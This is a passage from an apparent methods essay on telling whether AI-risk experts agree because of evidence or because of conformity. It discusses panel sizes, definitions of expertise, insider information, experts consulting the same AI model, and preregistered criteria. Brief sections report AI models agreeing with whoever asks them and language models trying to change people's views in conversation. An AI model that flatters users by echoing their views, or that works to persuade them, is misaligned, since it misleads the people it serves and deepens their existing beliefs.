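| 100 (one of the three groups) | 39 points | 18 points |
| 300 | 23 points | 10 points |
| 1,500 | 10 points | 5 points |

Only about 10 per cent of the people Field emailed took part, so a panel of 1,500 might need 15,000 invitations. A panel of a few hundred is realistic. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), an experiment on how AI researchers would respond to a possibly conscious AI, each of the three groups had between 168 and 179 researchers. Company staff will be the hardest to recruit. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its panel, only 20 of its industry members worked for five leading AI companies.

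Experiments that vary the name attached to an argument can make better use of a small panel by having each person rate several arguments. Javdani and Chang found that replacing a mainstream name with a less mainstream one lowered economists' agreement by 22 per cent of a standard deviation. If 300 people each rated one argument, the margin of error would be 23 per cent of a standard deviation, and the study would miss an effect of that size about half the time. If each person rated six arguments, three under each kind of name, the margin would fall to about 9 per cent, even if each person's ratings were uncorrelated. Adding more arguments would reduce it further, but participants might then guess what the study was about.

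### Who belongs, and what only insiders know

People disagree about who counts as an expert on AI risk, and the definition a study uses can determine its result. A panel of safety researchers would look very worried, and a panel of machine-learning professors less so. The team should choose several definitions in advance, based for instance on publications, employers and peer nominations, and report the results for each.

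Skeptics may also decline to take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, declined to join a large survey because he thought many of its questions assumed that AI threatens humanity's existence. Skeptics would be less likely to decline if some of them helped write the questions. To study who enters and leaves the field, the team could recruit applicants to AI safety fellowships, including those who are rejected, and keep surveying people after they leave the field.

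Company staff may respond to evidence that outsiders can't see. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Suppose an OpenAI employee saw worrying behaviour in June and raised her estimate of AI risk then. An outsider who knew only the public dates would think she had changed her mind without evidence, perhaps to fit in with her colleagues. The team should ask staff whether unpublished information affected their answers, without asking what it was.

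Outside evaluators might be able to judge how strong such evidence is. Amodei proposed giving them "employee-like access" to AI companies, and Altman quickly committed to it. But the evaluators would need permission to share even a rating of the evidence, and after months in a company's office they might pick up its employees' views.

### When experts ask the same AI model

Experts can also come to agree because they consult the same AI model, even if they never speak to each other. Suppose 100 experts each average their own estimate with the model's. All the errors are the same typical size, and the experts' own errors are unrelated to each other and to the model's. Each expert becomes more accurate, because averaging two unrelated errors halves the variance. But half of the remaining variance comes from the model's error, which all 100 share. The group's average is therefore about as accurate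 as that of four experts who didn't use the model, when it would have been as accurate as that of 100 if nobody had used it.

Experts who use different models may be less exposed. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) had several models answer a survey for security experts and found only weak agreement between the models' answers. The same model also often gave different answers when asked again, which would make experts' errors less alike. But that was one survey on another subject, and models' answers might be more similar on a topic as widely discussed as AI risk.

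AI models could also push the two camps apart. A recent survey is titled *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026). If a model agrees with whoever is asking, both worried researchers and skeptics will come away holding their original views more strongly. Each camp would then look more united, even though its members had only heard their own opinions repeated back to them.

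The team should therefore record which models people consult about AI risk, what they ask, and their estimates before and after. It could also ask a random half of the panel not to use AI for one survey, though it couldn't be sure they complied. A warning might also help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), language models tried to change people's views in conversation, and people who had first read a short warning were harder to persuade.

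### Fixing the meaning of the results in advance

Both camps will be tempted to explain away results they dislike, so the team should publish its criteria before the first survey, after a worried researcher and a skeptic have approved them. They might look like this:

| Test | Counts towards evidence | Counts towards conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Named and anonymous answers | The 95% interval for the gap lies entirely within 15 points of zero | Named answers are at least 10 points closer to the majority view in the person's own group, and the interval excludes zero |
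| Planted mistakes | People spot them about equally often under either name, by the same 15-point standard | People spot them at least 15 points less often under a name from their own camp, and the interval excludes zero |
| Cruxes | Both camps move at least half as far as they predicted, including when the news is unwelcome | People move less than a quarter as far as they predicted, but do move when leaders of their camp speak |
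| Open letters and public appeals | People with many contacts among the signatories move no further than others | They move further, did not do so before the letter, and report no unpublished information |

Any other result would be inconclusive, and with 300 people, many results would be. The margin for the first test is about 10 points, so the estimated gap would have to be under 5 points to count towards evidence as the cause. The team might also find different causes in different groups, for instance if skeptics responded to their cruxes while company staff hid their worries.

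If the tests conflict, the cruxes should count most in deciding whether a camp's agreement is evidence-driven, because they directly test whether its members' views change with the evidence.
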